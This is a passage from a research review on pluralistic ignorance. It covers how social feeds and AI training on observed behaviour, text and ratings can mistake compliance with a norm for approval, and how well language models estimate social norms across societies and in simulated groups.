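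The 2023 experiments led people to think others were more accepting of hostility, while the Bluesky study apparently led them to think others were less accepting of it. Brady's explanation for the Bluesky result would explain this difference if people in the earlier experiments saw fewer angry replies. In both cases, people ended up overestimating how hostile or divided their groups were.

### Simulated changes to feeds

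Researchers outside the platforms can rarely change a whole network at once, so some simulate one. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) created 500 artificial users, each played by a language model with a profile based on an American election survey. The users could write posts about news headlines, repost others' posts and follow one another. Each user's timeline showed ten posts, five from accounts the user followed and five popular posts from other accounts. No people took part, so the results are only indirect evidence about social media.

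More partisan simulated users tended to attract more followers, but the correlation was weak (0.11). Larooij and Törnberg then tried six changes to the platform. One was to select the five outside posts by recency instead of popularity. This spread attention out considerably, and the most-followed user's average follower count fell from 203 to 56. But the link between partisanship and influence became stronger, perhaps because extreme posts stood out more among ordinary ones.

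Ranking the outside posts by signs of empathy and reasoning weakened the link with partisanship and led users to follow slightly more accounts from the other party, but it made attention somewhat more unequal. Showing users more posts from the other side or hiding follower counts did little to change who followed whom.

The chronological result is compatible with the one from Bluesky because Brady and colleagues measured what people saw and believed over eight weeks, while Larooij and Törnberg measured who gained an audience as the network grew. A chronological feed could reduce the outrage people see today and still help extreme accounts gain followers over time.

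Larooij and Törnberg conclude that the problems may come from the structure of the platforms more than from their ranking. Their basic platform is weak evidence for this, because half of each timeline was already popular posts. The chronological version is better evidence, because users still mostly followed members of their own party. The basic results were similar with two other language models, but all of these models may exaggerate how partisans behave. Larooij and Törnberg call the findings a starting point and warn that language models can carry biases.

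### From beliefs to behavior

The Bluesky experiment is good evidence that ranking changes what people believe about their online networks, because the researchers assigned the feeds at random. Evidence that these beliefs change what people do is weaker, especially for offline behavior.

Earlier research did find effects on what people post. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) argued in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* that people learn to express more outrage over time because others respond positively when they do. They studied 7,331 Twitter users and 12.7 million tweets, and ran two experiments with 240 participants. The cause tested on Bluesky was different, and people may post more outrage when others reward their own posts yet not change what they post after seeing more outrage from other people.

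Social media feeds seem to affect political feelings quickly. Beckwith, writing for the American Association for the Advancement of Science, describes an experiment that reordered feeds on X, formerly Twitter. Small changes in how much hostile political content people saw altered their feelings toward the opposing party within days. But those feelings are private attitudes, which can change without any change in what people think others approve of.

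Kim (2026), in *A Social Norms Approach to Youth Social Media Design*, describes a case closer to pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense. She argues that many young people want to share ordinary moments with people they trust, but hold back because an earnest post might look like trying too hard. They privately reject the norm of polished posting but follow it because they think their peers accept it. Her evidence comes mainly from interviews and design studies, which cannot establish that the belief causes the behavior.

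*Social media users experience more political hostility*, a survey covering many countries, found that people driven by status were hostile both online and face to face. This fits the idea that platforms make hostile people more visible without necessarily making anyone more hostile, though the survey relied on self-reports and could not establish causes.

A feed might still affect offline life in less obvious ways. An employee whose feed leads her to think that most supporters of the other party despise her may stop discussing politics at lunch, and her colleagues may take her silence for agreement. To test this, researchers would have to randomly assign people to different feeds and then record what they say to those around them. Brady and colleagues recorded only posting, liking and sharing on the platform.

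## When an AI system learns norms from behavior

People who read a feed judge what others think from what others post. AI developers do something similar when they train systems on records of what people have chosen, written or rated. Some of those people were following a norm they privately rejected. A system that treats their compliance as approval will learn the norm as if those people had wanted it.

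### Learning from choices

In reinforcement learning, a developer writes a reward function, which is a rule for scoring outcomes, and a system learns by trial and error which actions score highest. The rule is easy to write for chess, where a win can count as 1 and a loss as −1, but hard for cleaning a table. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the system instead observes people's choices and looks for a reward function that would make those choices sensible.

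Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery, and recommendations based on the estimates improved route quality by 16 to 24 percent. Route choice is a favorable case for inferring preferences from behavior, because few drivers choose a road out of concern for what others will think. Even so, more than one reward function can usually explain the same behavior, which researchers call the identification problem.

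A simpler method, imitation learning, copies what people do in each situation without modeling their reasons. A system that imitated husbands in Riyadh would learn that they seldom let their wives work outside the home, and its predictions would be accurate until conditions changed. People's reasons matter when predicting behavior under new conditions. For example, Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, so there was little record of how Danes would buy cars under a lower tax. Economists estimated buyers' preferences from their behavior under the high tax and used them to predict the effect of a cut. Publishing a poll also changes conditions, so predicting its effect requires knowing why people had been complying.

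### Two men who refuse

Suppose a man signs his wife up for a job service when

a + k(w − 0.5) > 0

Here a is his private attitude, which is positive if he favors women working outside the home. The variable w is the share of other men he believes support it, and k is the weight he puts on their views. If he thinks fewer than half support it, the second term pushes him toward refusing. The table shows two men who have the same score for different reasons.

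| | Private attitude (a) | Weight on others (k) | Score if he believes 20% support it | Score if he believes 80% support it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First man | −0.1 | 0 | −0.1, refuses | −0.1, refuses |
| Second man | +0.2 | 1 | 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, refuses | 0.2 + 0.3 = +0.5, signs up |

The first man opposes the idea and doesn't care what others think. The second favors it but believes that four in five men disagree with him. As long as he believes that, he behaves the same way as the first man.

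Watching the two men for longer doesn't help a system tell them apart. Many systems assume that people choose somewhat randomly but pick the better option more often. If the chance of signing up is 1/(1 + e^(−10 × score)), each man signs up about 27 percent of the time, so a thousand decisions by one look like a thousand by the other. But if both come to believe that 80 percent support it, the first man still signs up 27 percent of the time, while the second does so 99 percent of the time.

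A system that ignored beliefs and assumed that a man signs up when a > 0 would estimate both men's attitudes at −0.1. This is correct for the first man but 0.3 too low for the second, so the system would mistake his approval for disapproval. More data of the same kind would only increase its confidence in the wrong estimate.

### Data that would tell them apart

Anonymous answers measure *a* directly if people are honest. Asking each man to guess how many others agree measures *w*, but that is not enough by itself, because the first man may also believe that only 20 percent support women working and not act on that belief.

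Changing w, as Bursztyn and colleagues did by showing charts to Saudi husbands, reveals whether the belief matters, but not necessarily whether the person approves. A third man with a = −0.2 and k = 1 refuses when he believes that 20 percent support the idea (−0.5) and signs up when he believes that 80 percent do (+0.1). He changes his behavior just as the second man does, but he opposes the idea and is going along with what he believes is the majority.

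The second man signs up once he believes that more than 30 percent agree, and the third only once he believes that more than 70 percent do. A man who acts while he thinks his side is in the minority must favor the idea himself. To distinguish the two men, a researcher would have to tell different people different true figures, for instance about different groups, or ask for private attitudes as well, as Bursztyn and colleagues did. Treating 50 percent as the dividing line is also an assumption. Someone who fears even a few hostile neighbors may need to believe that 90 percent agree before he acts on a view he holds, so anonymous answers are still the most direct evidence of private attitudes.

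Before correcting a record of behavior for social pressure, a developer should have measurements of people's attitudes or beliefs. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) asks whether developers should correct human feedback for social pressure at all. A correction presupposes "true" values behind the behavior, which may not exist. It could also remove valuable information, and someone could abuse it to get rid of inconvenient feedback. Abuse is a real danger here because the formula can reconcile almost any refusal with approval. With a = +0.4, k = 2 and w = 0.2, a man who strongly favors the idea still refuses. Without measurements, anyone who dislikes a norm could therefore claim that its followers secretly reject it.

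### What text and ratings record

Language models, the systems behind chatbots, first learn by predicting the next word in large amounts of text, and people who keep quiet contribute nothing to that text. *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani, 2025) argues that this method also favors views that are already common in the text and smooths over rarer ones. The result is skewed because the text overrepresents English-speaking and better-off people.

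In the earlier example, 80 of 100 people privately favor change, but only ten speak up for it and 30 defend the old norm. If each speaker writes one post, a quarter of the posts favor change. A system that always produced the most common view in these posts would defend the old norm, although four in five people privately reject it. Real systems vary their answers, so they would do this less consistently.

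In the next stage, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers ask people to compare a model's answers and train it to give more of the kind they prefer. A rater working alone has less reason to conform than a husband sitting among his neighbors, so ratings may be closer to private attitudes than public behavior is. But raters also have beliefs about other people. *Position* (2026), a paper on which human preferences AI systems should learn, argues that raters choose the answer that feels right given what they already believe. A system trained on their choices then reproduces their misconceptions, although they would say they wanted accuracy. Most men in the Riyadh experiment underestimated their neighbors' support for women working. If men like them compared two estimates of that support, many would probably prefer the one that was too low.

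One remedy is to ask raters what they would prefer if one of their beliefs turned out to be false. For the second man, this means asking what he would do if 80 percent of men agreed with him. *Position* considers this a real but partial improvement, because people's existing beliefs can still influence their answers.

Some raters may have no attitude to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) draws on survey research showing that people routinely answer questions about which they have no opinion, and argues that many ratings reflect no genuine preference. It asks developers to distinguish people who disagree from people who have no view. The distinction matters for norms because when a rater has no attitude, a is zero and the score is just k(w − 0.5). Someone who has never thought about how much students ought to drink may rate answers by what he supposes other people think.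 If many raters make the same wrong guess, their ratings will look like broad agreement.

### Earlier attempts to allow for false beliefs

Researchers have tried for more than a decade to infer what people want when their choices don't clearly show it. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) begins with a person who smokes every day but wishes to quit. A system could predict the smoking well and still be wrong about what the person values. The paper therefore models people who may have false beliefs and give in to temptation. It uses Bayesian inference, which starts with a probability for each possible explanation and raises the probability of those that fit the evidence best.

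In one example, a person takes an unnecessarily long route to a vegetarian cafe. She may be avoiding a donut store that would tempt her, she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing it was closed, or she may have chosen badly. The model gives a probability for each of several explanations, and people who judged similar scenes also gave a range of explanations. In another example, someone buys donuts on two of three occasions, yet the model gives a 59 percent probability that he prefers the cafe.

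The method could use a false belief about the neighbors in place of the false belief about the noodle shop, but it can only choose between explanations when the evidence fits one better than the other. Here the evidence fits both equally well, because the two men refuse equally often. If a developer starts by assuming that nine in ten such refusals come from men like the first, the system will still put the figure at nine in ten after a million refusals.

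In *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, Tan and Ong (2019) separated what people want from what they feel obliged to do. A visitor to a cafeteria in a foreign country might see one person walk across the room to return a tray, a second leave a tray on the table, and a third scold the second. Because a norm, unlike an individual's desires, applies to everyone in the room, the visitor can infer it by combining evidence from several people.

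Tan and Ong gave 200 Americans stories about returning trays and dropping litter. Participants thought a norm less likely after seeing someone break it, and more likely again after a bystander objected. The three models that included both norms and desires matched participants' judgments closely, with correlations from 0.83 to 0.98. A model with norms alone did much worse (0.38 for trays and 0.46 for litter). A model with desires alone did well for trays (0.94) but less well for litter (0.77), so the evidence that both are needed comes mostly from the littering story.

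A system built this way could learn that Saudi husbands faced a restriction without concluding that they liked it. However, Tan and Ong's participants took a bystander's objection as evidence that he personally wanted the rule followed. Willer and colleagues found students who criticized a dissenter in public but favored him in private, and a system that reasoned like Tan and Ong's participants would take that criticism as sincere. Tan and Ong's models have no variable for people's mistaken beliefs about what others approve of. Tan and Ong also explicitly leave aside how people infer what is approved from what is common, which is the inference that goes wrong in pluralistic ignorance.

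Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, asked how wrong a system's assumptions about behavior can be before it learns the wrong preferences. In their framework, the system assumes a rule for how preferences produce behavior, which may differ from the true rule, and infers preferences that would produce the observed behavior under the assumed rule. Some mistakes are harmless, such as inferring rewards that are all twice their true size, because the same actions remain best. The mistake about the second man matters because it reverses which action he privately favors. Skalse and Abate think that no model of human behavior will ever be error-free, except perhaps in narrow settings, so they see the practical task as finding which errors matter.

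More recent work has tried to rely less on assumptions. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed in 2018 that it is generally impossible to infer both a person's preferences and how they make decisions from behavior alone. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites this result and proposes learning the connection between behavior and preferences from examples. For a misperceived norm, those examples would have to include people whose private attitudes had already been measured, so anonymous answers would still be needed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers people who are still learning while the system observes them, as a husband does when he sees a chart of his neighbors' views.

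Nothing signals the error when a system's assumption is wrong. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) points out that the method still has a well-defined answer, but the answer need not match the person's real preferences.

### The case for trusting average behavior

Dvorak and Fischbacher (2024) argue in *Social Learning with Intrinsic Preferences* that behavior is often still a fair guide to what people want, even when they copy each other, because a group of conformists is more likely to settle on something its members like.

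Their model can be written for a choice between two options, A and B, when everyone has the same preference for A:

odds of choosing A = m × (s/(1 − s))^f

The share of people expected to choose A is s. The odds of choosing A when opinion seems evenly split are m, so m = 2 means people then choose A twice as often as B. The strength of copying is f, and values above 1 mean people follow the majority more than in proportion to its size.

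Suppose m = 2 and f = 2. If people expect an even split, the odds are 2 to 1, so 67 percent choose A. Once they expect 67 percent, the odds rise to 2 × 2² = 8 to 1, or 89 percent, and the group soon chooses A almost unanimously. This happens whenever the share people initially expect to choose A is above one third. That threshold would be one half if people liked both options equally, and one fifth if m were 4. The stronger the shared preference, the harder it is for a group to get stuck with the other option.

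In their experiment, 174 students at the University of Konstanz chose between pairs of paintings and between pairs of answers to knowledge questions. They made the first 50 choices in each task alone. Before each of the last ten, they saw what five others had chosen alone. Dvorak and Fischbacher used the earlier choices to predict what each student would have picked without that information, which let them separate liking from copying. Both influenced choices in both tasks. The average value of f was about 1.2 for paintings and 2.6 for questions, but the estimate for paintings was uncertain enough that the true average could be below 1.

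They then simulated 100 rounds of choices with the students' estimated preferences and tendencies to copy. The option that most of the group ended up choosing generally matched the group's average preference. Larger sets of simulations with invented preferences gave the same result across a wide range of settings.

This is a strong argument for a default. Most everyday choices, such as what to eat or which route to drive, carry little social penalty, so a system that suspected hidden disagreement everywhere would often be wrong. Researchers who study pluralistic ignorance also tend to choose topics where they expect a gap, so their results cannot show how often popular behavior is unwanted.

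The argument fails in several circumstances. In Dvorak and Fischbacher's own simulations, for example, conformists could all end up choosing the unpopular option when a fifth of the group strongly preferred it and the others only mildly preferred the popular one. In the Emperor's Dilemma, a handful of believers had a similar effect.

The outcome also depends on how many people choose A at first. In the example with m = 2 and f = 2, if only 10 percent do, the odds in the next round are 2 × (1/9)², so about 2 percent choose it, even though everyone prefers it. A norm inherited from a time when people wanted something else starts this way, with few people choosing what everyone now prefers. The baseline groups in San Diego got stuck like this.

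Dvorak and Fischbacher also assume that people's expectations eventually match what others do. That is less plausible when people see an unrepresentative sample, such as a feed ranked by engagement. Even someone who knows exactly how many people comply can be wrong about how many approve.

Finally, penalties make behavior less informative about what people want. In one condition, participants knew that an outsider would see their choices and then take 10 euros from one of six people. They conformed more when choosing paintings, but not when answering questions. A husband who expects years of disapproval from his relatives has more to lose than a student choosing a postcard of a painting.

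### The lock-in hypothesis

An AI system that learns from people also influences what they go on to say and do. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this feedback loop can entrench a population's beliefs, including false ones. A user tells a chatbot what he thinks, and its developers train the next version on conversations like his. When the new version repeats his view, he takes this as independent confirmation and becomes more confident, and the system then learns from that confidence. Both he and the system count the same evidence again each time the loop repeats.

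In their formal model, a group of users and one AI system estimate an unknown quantity. Users make their own noisy measurements, which are right on average. The system gives each user's belief a weight λ1, and each user gives the system's belief a weight λ2, where a weight of 1 means trusting it as much as one's own. With N − 1 users, beliefs lock in when

(N − 1) × λ1 × λ2 > 1

The left side is the factor by which the loop multiplies the weight of old opinions on each round trip. At 0.9, that weight shrinks and new measurements bring everyone to the true value. At 1.1, it grows by 10 percent each time, so early errors persist and the group becomes confident in a false value, as it did in every simulated run at 1.1.

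Qiu and colleagues call the condition weak because, with 100 users, weights only slightly above 0.1 meet it. But whether it is weak depends on how the system combines opinions. If the system counted its 100 users as one averaged opinion, λ1 would be 0.01, and beliefs would lock in only if users trusted the system more than themselves. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. They also leave open how fact-checking, or information the system gets from elsewhere, would affect the loop.

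Qiu and colleagues next simulated the loop with 100 artificial people, all played by the language model GPT-4.1-Nano. These people held opinions on four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline would benefit future generations. In each round, they consulted an authority that they believed was an expert but that only summarized their own views. Opinions converged on every topic, usually near one extreme. But the authority had no other source of knowledge, the people received no new evidence, and the researchers told them how much to trust the authority. The simulation therefore shows what such a loop can do, not how strong it is in real life.

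Qiu and colleagues' evidence from real users comes from WildChat, about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with versions of ChatGPT over a year. If new versions feed users' views back to them, the diversity of ideas in users' messages should begin to fall faster when a new version arrives. The researchers measured diversity for concepts related to morality, politics or religion, and the trend turned downward after all three version changes they could study. Over the whole year, diversity fell among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. When they followed the most active 1 percent of users individually, all six of their measures pointed toward less diversity after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant at the 5 percent level.

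These results are suggestive at best. Qiu and colleagues do not know why the drops occurred, and other things may have changed at the same time. Users can also raise a narrower range of subjects without changing their beliefs about any of them.

The hypothesis concerns beliefs in general, and Qiu and colleagues did not test misperceived norms. Their users' measurements scatter evenly around the truth, whereas pluralistic ignorance biases what people see in one direction. If most supporters of a change keep quiet, observers who trust what they see will underestimate support even without an AI system. Weakening the loop would not correct this, because the error is in what they observe.

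An AI system could still make such an error worse. Suppose the second man consults a chatbot trained on a public record of refusals and reads in its answer that almost nobody supports women working outside the home. His estimate of support falls from 20 percent to zero, his score falls from −0.1 to −0.3, and his next refusal adds to the record. To test this, researchers would have to measure people's private attitudes and their guesses about others' attitudes, train a system only on what those people do in public, and see whether consulting it made their guesses less accurate.

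## What language models know about norms, and whether they can correct misperceptions

A husband in Riyadh who asks a chatbot what people there think of women working outside the home may want to know what people do, what they privately approve of, or what they think others approve of. In 2017 these differed widely. Few Saudi women worked outside the home, but 87 percent of the young married men surveyed in Riyadh agreed that women should be allowed to. On average, the men guessed that 63 percent of the others surveyed agreed.

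A language model that reported the men's guess about each other's opinions as their actual opinions would repeat their misperception as fact. The husband would probably not notice, because the answer would match what he already believed. A model could also make the opposite mistake and assume that people know what others think. It would then describe private opinion correctly but miss that people misperceive it.

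A test can detect these mistakes only if it uses a behavior on which people's private attitudes differ from the norm they perceive. Most tests use everyday manners, where researchers have no particular reason to expect a difference.

### Everyday manners in the United States

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues compared language models with 555 Americans in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025). They paired 37 behaviors, such as crying or flirting, with 15 situations, such as a bus or a job interview, to make 555 scenarios. Each participant rated 50 of them from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The models instead estimated the average rating that Americans would give.

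GPT-4.5's estimates were off by 0.68 points on average, and no participant's own ratings were as close to the group average. Three models released later in 2025 had slightly larger errors: 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4. Each was closer to the group average than at least 98 percent of participants. Only the models could use decimals, but even after their estimates were rounded, they were closer than at least 96 percent of participants.

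The difference in tasks matters more than the exact figures. Suppose half of a group gives a behavior a 3 and the other half gives it a 7, for an average of 5. Every member's rating is two points from the average, even if they all know exactly how opinion divides, while a model that answers 5 has no error. Strimling and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks differ, but argue that people who rate appropriateness are reporting their impression of a shared standard more than a personal preference.

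If that is right, the ratings measure perceived norms, and a model that matches them has also learned people's mistakes about one another. The comparison with individuals is unfair if the ratings are private views instead. The distinction hardly matters for most of these scenarios, but it would for heavy drinking. Princeton students in 1993 might well have rated drinking at a party as more appropriate than their own comfort with it would suggest.

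GPT-4.5 mistakenly estimated 2.7 for reading in church, which participants rated 6.4, probably because the participants thought of hymns and scripture. It also estimated 7.4 for kissing at the movies, which participants rated 4.6. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books show such kisses more often than they show the people nearby being annoyed. This would be another case of biased sampling, caused by fiction rather than a vocal minority.

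The models also tended to err in the same direction. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60, so checking one chatbot's answer against another's gives less independent confirmation than it seems to.

### Everyday manners in 90 societies

Models do much worse at estimating how norms differ between countries. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) tested GPT-5, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro against a survey in which more than 25,000 people in 90 societies rated 150 scenarios on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. The models had to estimate the average rating in each society.

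The models underestimated the differences between societies, which were on average 43 to 49 percent as large in their estimates as in the survey. They were also poor at identifying which societies were more permissive. For a given scenario, the correlation between estimated and actual ratings across societies averaged only 0.23 to 0.33, where 1 would be a perfect match.

The models did best on kissing and flirting and worst on ordinary acts such as talking or reading a newspaper. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more explicitly about differences in what they find vulgar. If so, a model's knowledge of a norm depends partly on how much people discuss it, and models may know less about the kind of norms this report covers. For example, most of the Saudi men surveyed in 2020 said their friends and relatives rarely discussed whether women should work outside the home.

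Asking in the local language helped only modestly. Respondents in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model reproduced the difference between the two countries, whether asked in English or Arabic. When the researchers named no society, the models' answers were closest to their own estimates for the United States in three of four cases. In the fourth, the United States was second closest.

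The survey is an imperfect benchmark because about 70 percent of the respondents were students and none of the samples was nationally representative. But asking GPT-5 specifically about university students barely improved its accuracy, so the unusual sample probably does not explain the result. Eriksson and colleagues could not tell whether the models lack knowledge of particular societies or have it but fail to turn it into the right numbers.

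Developers have since released newer models in all these families, which may do better, but the evidence so far is not encouraging. GPT-5.4 understated the differences between societies slightly more than GPT-5 did, and GPT-5 estimated American ratings less accurately than the older GPT-4.5.

### How people react when someone breaks a norm

All four models in the 90-society study also rated everyday behavior as less acceptable than the respondents did, by 0.19 to 0.64 points on average. Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) found similar harshness in *Beyond Right and Wrong*, a study of reactions to broken norms. They asked 871 Americans how other people would and should react to 450 situations from a dataset of everyday conduct, such as a man wearing his brother's underwear. Participants answered separately for close friends and family, acquaintances such as coworkers, and strangers.

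People often expected others to do nothing, which made up 22 percent of the reactions they predicted from friends and family, 38 percent from acquaintances and 60 percent from strangers. Confrontation made up 35 percent of predicted reactions from friends and family and 8 percent from strangers. People also thought that others would gossip but should not.

The six models that Rai and colleagues tested predicted more punishment. The three open models, which anyone can download, overstated gossip among acquaintances by up to 66 percent. When the researchers asked what people should do, the models switched from gossip to verbal confrontation, whereas participants still preferred restraint. The three closed models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, all since superseded) were more likely to predict that strangers would do nothing. Accuracy generally fell as the relationship became more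 distant, although the paper gives two conflicting sets of average accuracy figures.

The human answers are also predictions, because nobody observed how friends or strangers behaved. Rai and colleagues point out that people may already overestimate how harshly others would react. If they do, the models exaggerate a misperception. The models' answers may reflect outrage overrepresented in their training text, or later training that rewards decisive answers, but the researchers did not test either cause.

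An exaggerated fear of punishment can keep a norm in place even when people know that most others privately reject it. The formula for the San Diego game gives a tipping threshold of 25 percent when the benefit is 10 and the largest penalty is 20. If a chatbot leads someone to expect a penalty of 40, that person will wait until 37.5 percent of the group has switched.

Rai and colleagues warn that widespread use of such models could produce "AI-mediated pluralistic ignorance", in which people come to think their communities are more punitive than they are. This is a conjecture, because they compared models' answers with people's but did not test whether seeing the models' answers changes what people expect of their friends.

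### Predicting the climate perception gap

The most relevant test concerns support for climate action, where private attitudes and perceived norms are known to differ. In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) used the survey of 125 countries that asked people whether they would give 1 percent of their income to fight global warming and how many others would. They asked four models to estimate each country's average guess about others.

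The prompts ranged from naming only the country to also giving average age, education, income, temperature and, most importantly, the share of people who had said they were willing to give. The table shows the models' errors, measured as the average distance, in percentage points, between a model's estimate and people's actual average guess.

| Model | Average gap with full information | Error with country name only | Error with private willingness added | Error on 24 U.S. climate opinions |
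|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 27.3 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 8.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 24.0 | 8.1 | 5.4 | 3.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.4 | 9.0 | 13.8 | 17.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 14.2 | 13.0 | 14.9 | No answers |

The true average gap, counting every country equally, was 28.7 points, so Claude's estimate was very close. But the prompt gave Claude private willingness, so it only had to estimate people's guesses. The correlation between its estimated gaps and the real ones across countries (0.77) is also less impressive than it sounds, because private willingness is part of both. A model that answered "40 percent" for every country would also have estimated larger gaps where more people were willing to give, which is where the real gaps tend to be larger.

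GPT-4o mini and Gemini became less accurate when they received the survey data. In Argentina, 62 percent of people were willing to give, but the average guess was that about 38 percent were. Subtracting only 15 points from the actual share, as GPT-4o mini did on average, would put the guess at 47 percent. Both models overestimated how accurately people judge one another's willingness to give, an error that would lead a researcher to overlook a perception gap.

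Simple regressions did about as well as the best language model. Powdthavee and Geiger fitted the regressions to four-fifths of the countries and tested them on the rest. The regressions were off by 4.7 to 4.8 points, and Claude by 4.6. The regressions learned from people's real guesses in about a hundred countries, and such data would not exist for a new topic. The language models did not need these data, although their training text may have included the survey, which appeared in early 2024.

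To check for memorized answers, the researchers swapped country names while leaving the other information unchanged, and accuracy hardly changed. They also replaced high willingness with low and low with high, which should greatly increase the error of a model that reasons from willingness. It did so for GPT-4o mini and Gemini, but Claude's error rose by only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The evidence that models were reasoning from the data they received is therefore weakest for Claude, which did best. Removing the willingness figures raised Claude's error by 1.5 points, though, so it made some use of them.

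All four models were less accurate in poorer countries and in countries where fewer people use the internet. The ranking also changed with the subject. For example, Llama was more accurate than Claude on American climate opinions. All four models are now old, and three were their developers' smaller, cheaper versions, so stronger models might do better.

The prompts also told the model to estimate people's beliefs about others, not their actual willingness to give. Someone chatting with a model would seldom make that distinction. The study did not include a question about how many people were willing to give, so it cannot show whether a model would answer 69 percent or 43 percent when asked plainly about public support.

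### Simulated groups

Other researchers have used models to play the members of a group, so they can watch a norm operate. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (YS, 2026) used eight models and 100 scenarios, such as a return-to-office policy or a neighborhood ban on gas leaf blowers. In each discussion, 20 copies of a model, called agents, each played one person.

In each scenario, YS told 16 agents that they privately opposed the policy and four that they supported it. Agents first gave their views in private, then held two rounds of discussion. A dissenter then announced serious concerns and asked, "Am I really the only one who feels this way?", and two more rounds followed. YS measured conformity as the share of opponents who did not speak against the policy, and counted a cascade when open opposition rose by more than 30 percentage points after the dissenter spoke.

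| Model | Conformity | Conformity with two instructions removed | Scenarios with a cascade |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 64% | 53% | 14% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 79% | 89% | 15% |
| Qwen3 235B | 82% | 69% | 26% |
| GPT-4o | 87% | 66% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90% | 70% | 6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92% | 84% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 92% | 52% | 9% |
| Kimi-K2.7 | 94% | 92% | 0% |

YS concludes that pluralistic ignorance emerges in all eight models. However, much of it was written into the instructions, which gave the agents their private views, explained why each opponent would think most others were supportive, and told opponents to fit in. An agent that follows these instructions will look pluralistically ignorant whatever it would have done without them.

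The third column addresses this objection. When YS removed both the statement about others' support and the goal of fitting in, conformity still ranged from 52 to 92 percent, though the average across models fell from 85 to 72 percent. Removing only the goal made a bigger difference than removing only the statement. DeepSeek's agents conformed more without the instructions than with them.

This is better evidence, but the remaining instructions were not neutral. The scenarios were written to make dissent socially risky, and agents apparently still read who had endorsed the policy and why opposing it would look bad. In the leaf blower scenario, for example, opposing the ban "could look like being anti-environment". Conformity was also between 80 and 88 percent at every level of authority, from a few casual remarks by peers to an order from the top. People would usually find a chief executive's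 order harder to oppose than a colleague's remark, so the agents may have been responding more to the presence of a stated policy than to social pressure.

The measure of conformity is loose too. A computer program scored remarks by looking for words such as "harmful" or "reasonable", and it counted neutral remarks as conforming. Suppose five of the 16 opponents speak against the policy, six ask questions about its cost, and five praise it. The conformity rate is 11 of 16, or 69 percent, although as many agents criticize the policy as praise it. Keyword scoring can also misread a sentence like "I have no concerns".

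People who checked the program's scoring of one model's discussions agreed with it 82 percent of the time and found more conformity than it did (70 percent versus 58 percent). The program therefore does not seem to have inflated that model's conformity rate. But the people also sorted agents into either conforming or dissenting, so their check does not show how many were noncommittal.

Pluralistic ignorance in the strict sense also requires agents to believe that they are in the minority. YS asked opponents in three models to estimate what share of the group privately opposed the policy, when the true figure was 80 percent. GPT-4o mini's agents guessed 66 percent on average, and only 15 percent of them guessed below half. Most of them were therefore not pluralistically ignorant by the strict definition, though their model counted as showing pluralistic ignorance in 69 of the 100 scenarios.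 GPT-4o's agents fit that definition much better, since they guessed 49 percent on average and 58 percent of them thought opponents were the minority. Kimi's reported figures cannot both be right, because its agents could not have guessed 42 percent on average if almost none guessed below 50.

The scarcity of cascades among simulated agents may be weak evidence about people. YS argues that simulated societies are too stable, because a single dissenter can bring down a human norm. But famous examples of collapse, such as Kuran's revolutions, leave out the dissenters whom everyone ignored, and the baseline groups in San Diego never changed. Researchers would have to put people through the same discussions to compare them with the agents, and YS proposes this as the next step.

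Stronger messages did not always produce more cascades. When a dissenter claimed to have spoken privately with several people who agreed, the cascade rate rose from 48 to 64 percent for GPT-4o and from 9 to 47 percent for Llama. When a dissenter claimed that an anonymous poll had found 80 percent opposition, the rates were only 25 percent for GPT-4o and 36 percent for Llama. In San Diego, a real poll moved five of six groups. The two cases are not equivalent, because the simulated agents had only one member's word for the poll, but someone who tested a norm correction on simulated people first might discard a message that works on real ones.

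### Simulated students

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLMs with Cognitive-Affective Personality Inference for Simulating Human Social-Psychological Behavior*, had four models answer as the students in Prentice and Miller's Princeton studies. They scored the results from 0 to 1 by how close the simulated averages and gaps came to the real ones. The models scored 0.75 to 0.88 with no description of the students, and 0.81 to 0.91 with a method that generates a personality and then a reaction to the situation before choosing an answer.

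These scores are easier to reach than they look, because each error is divided by the full range of the scale. Students rated their own comfort with drinking at about 5.3 and the average student's at about 7 on an 11-point scale. A model that gave 5.3 for both would have missed the misperception, yet it would score 1 on the first rating and 1 − 1.7/10 = 0.83 on the second. Deng and colleagues also score the gap between the two ratings, and the models did fairly well, but that scoring is just as lenient.

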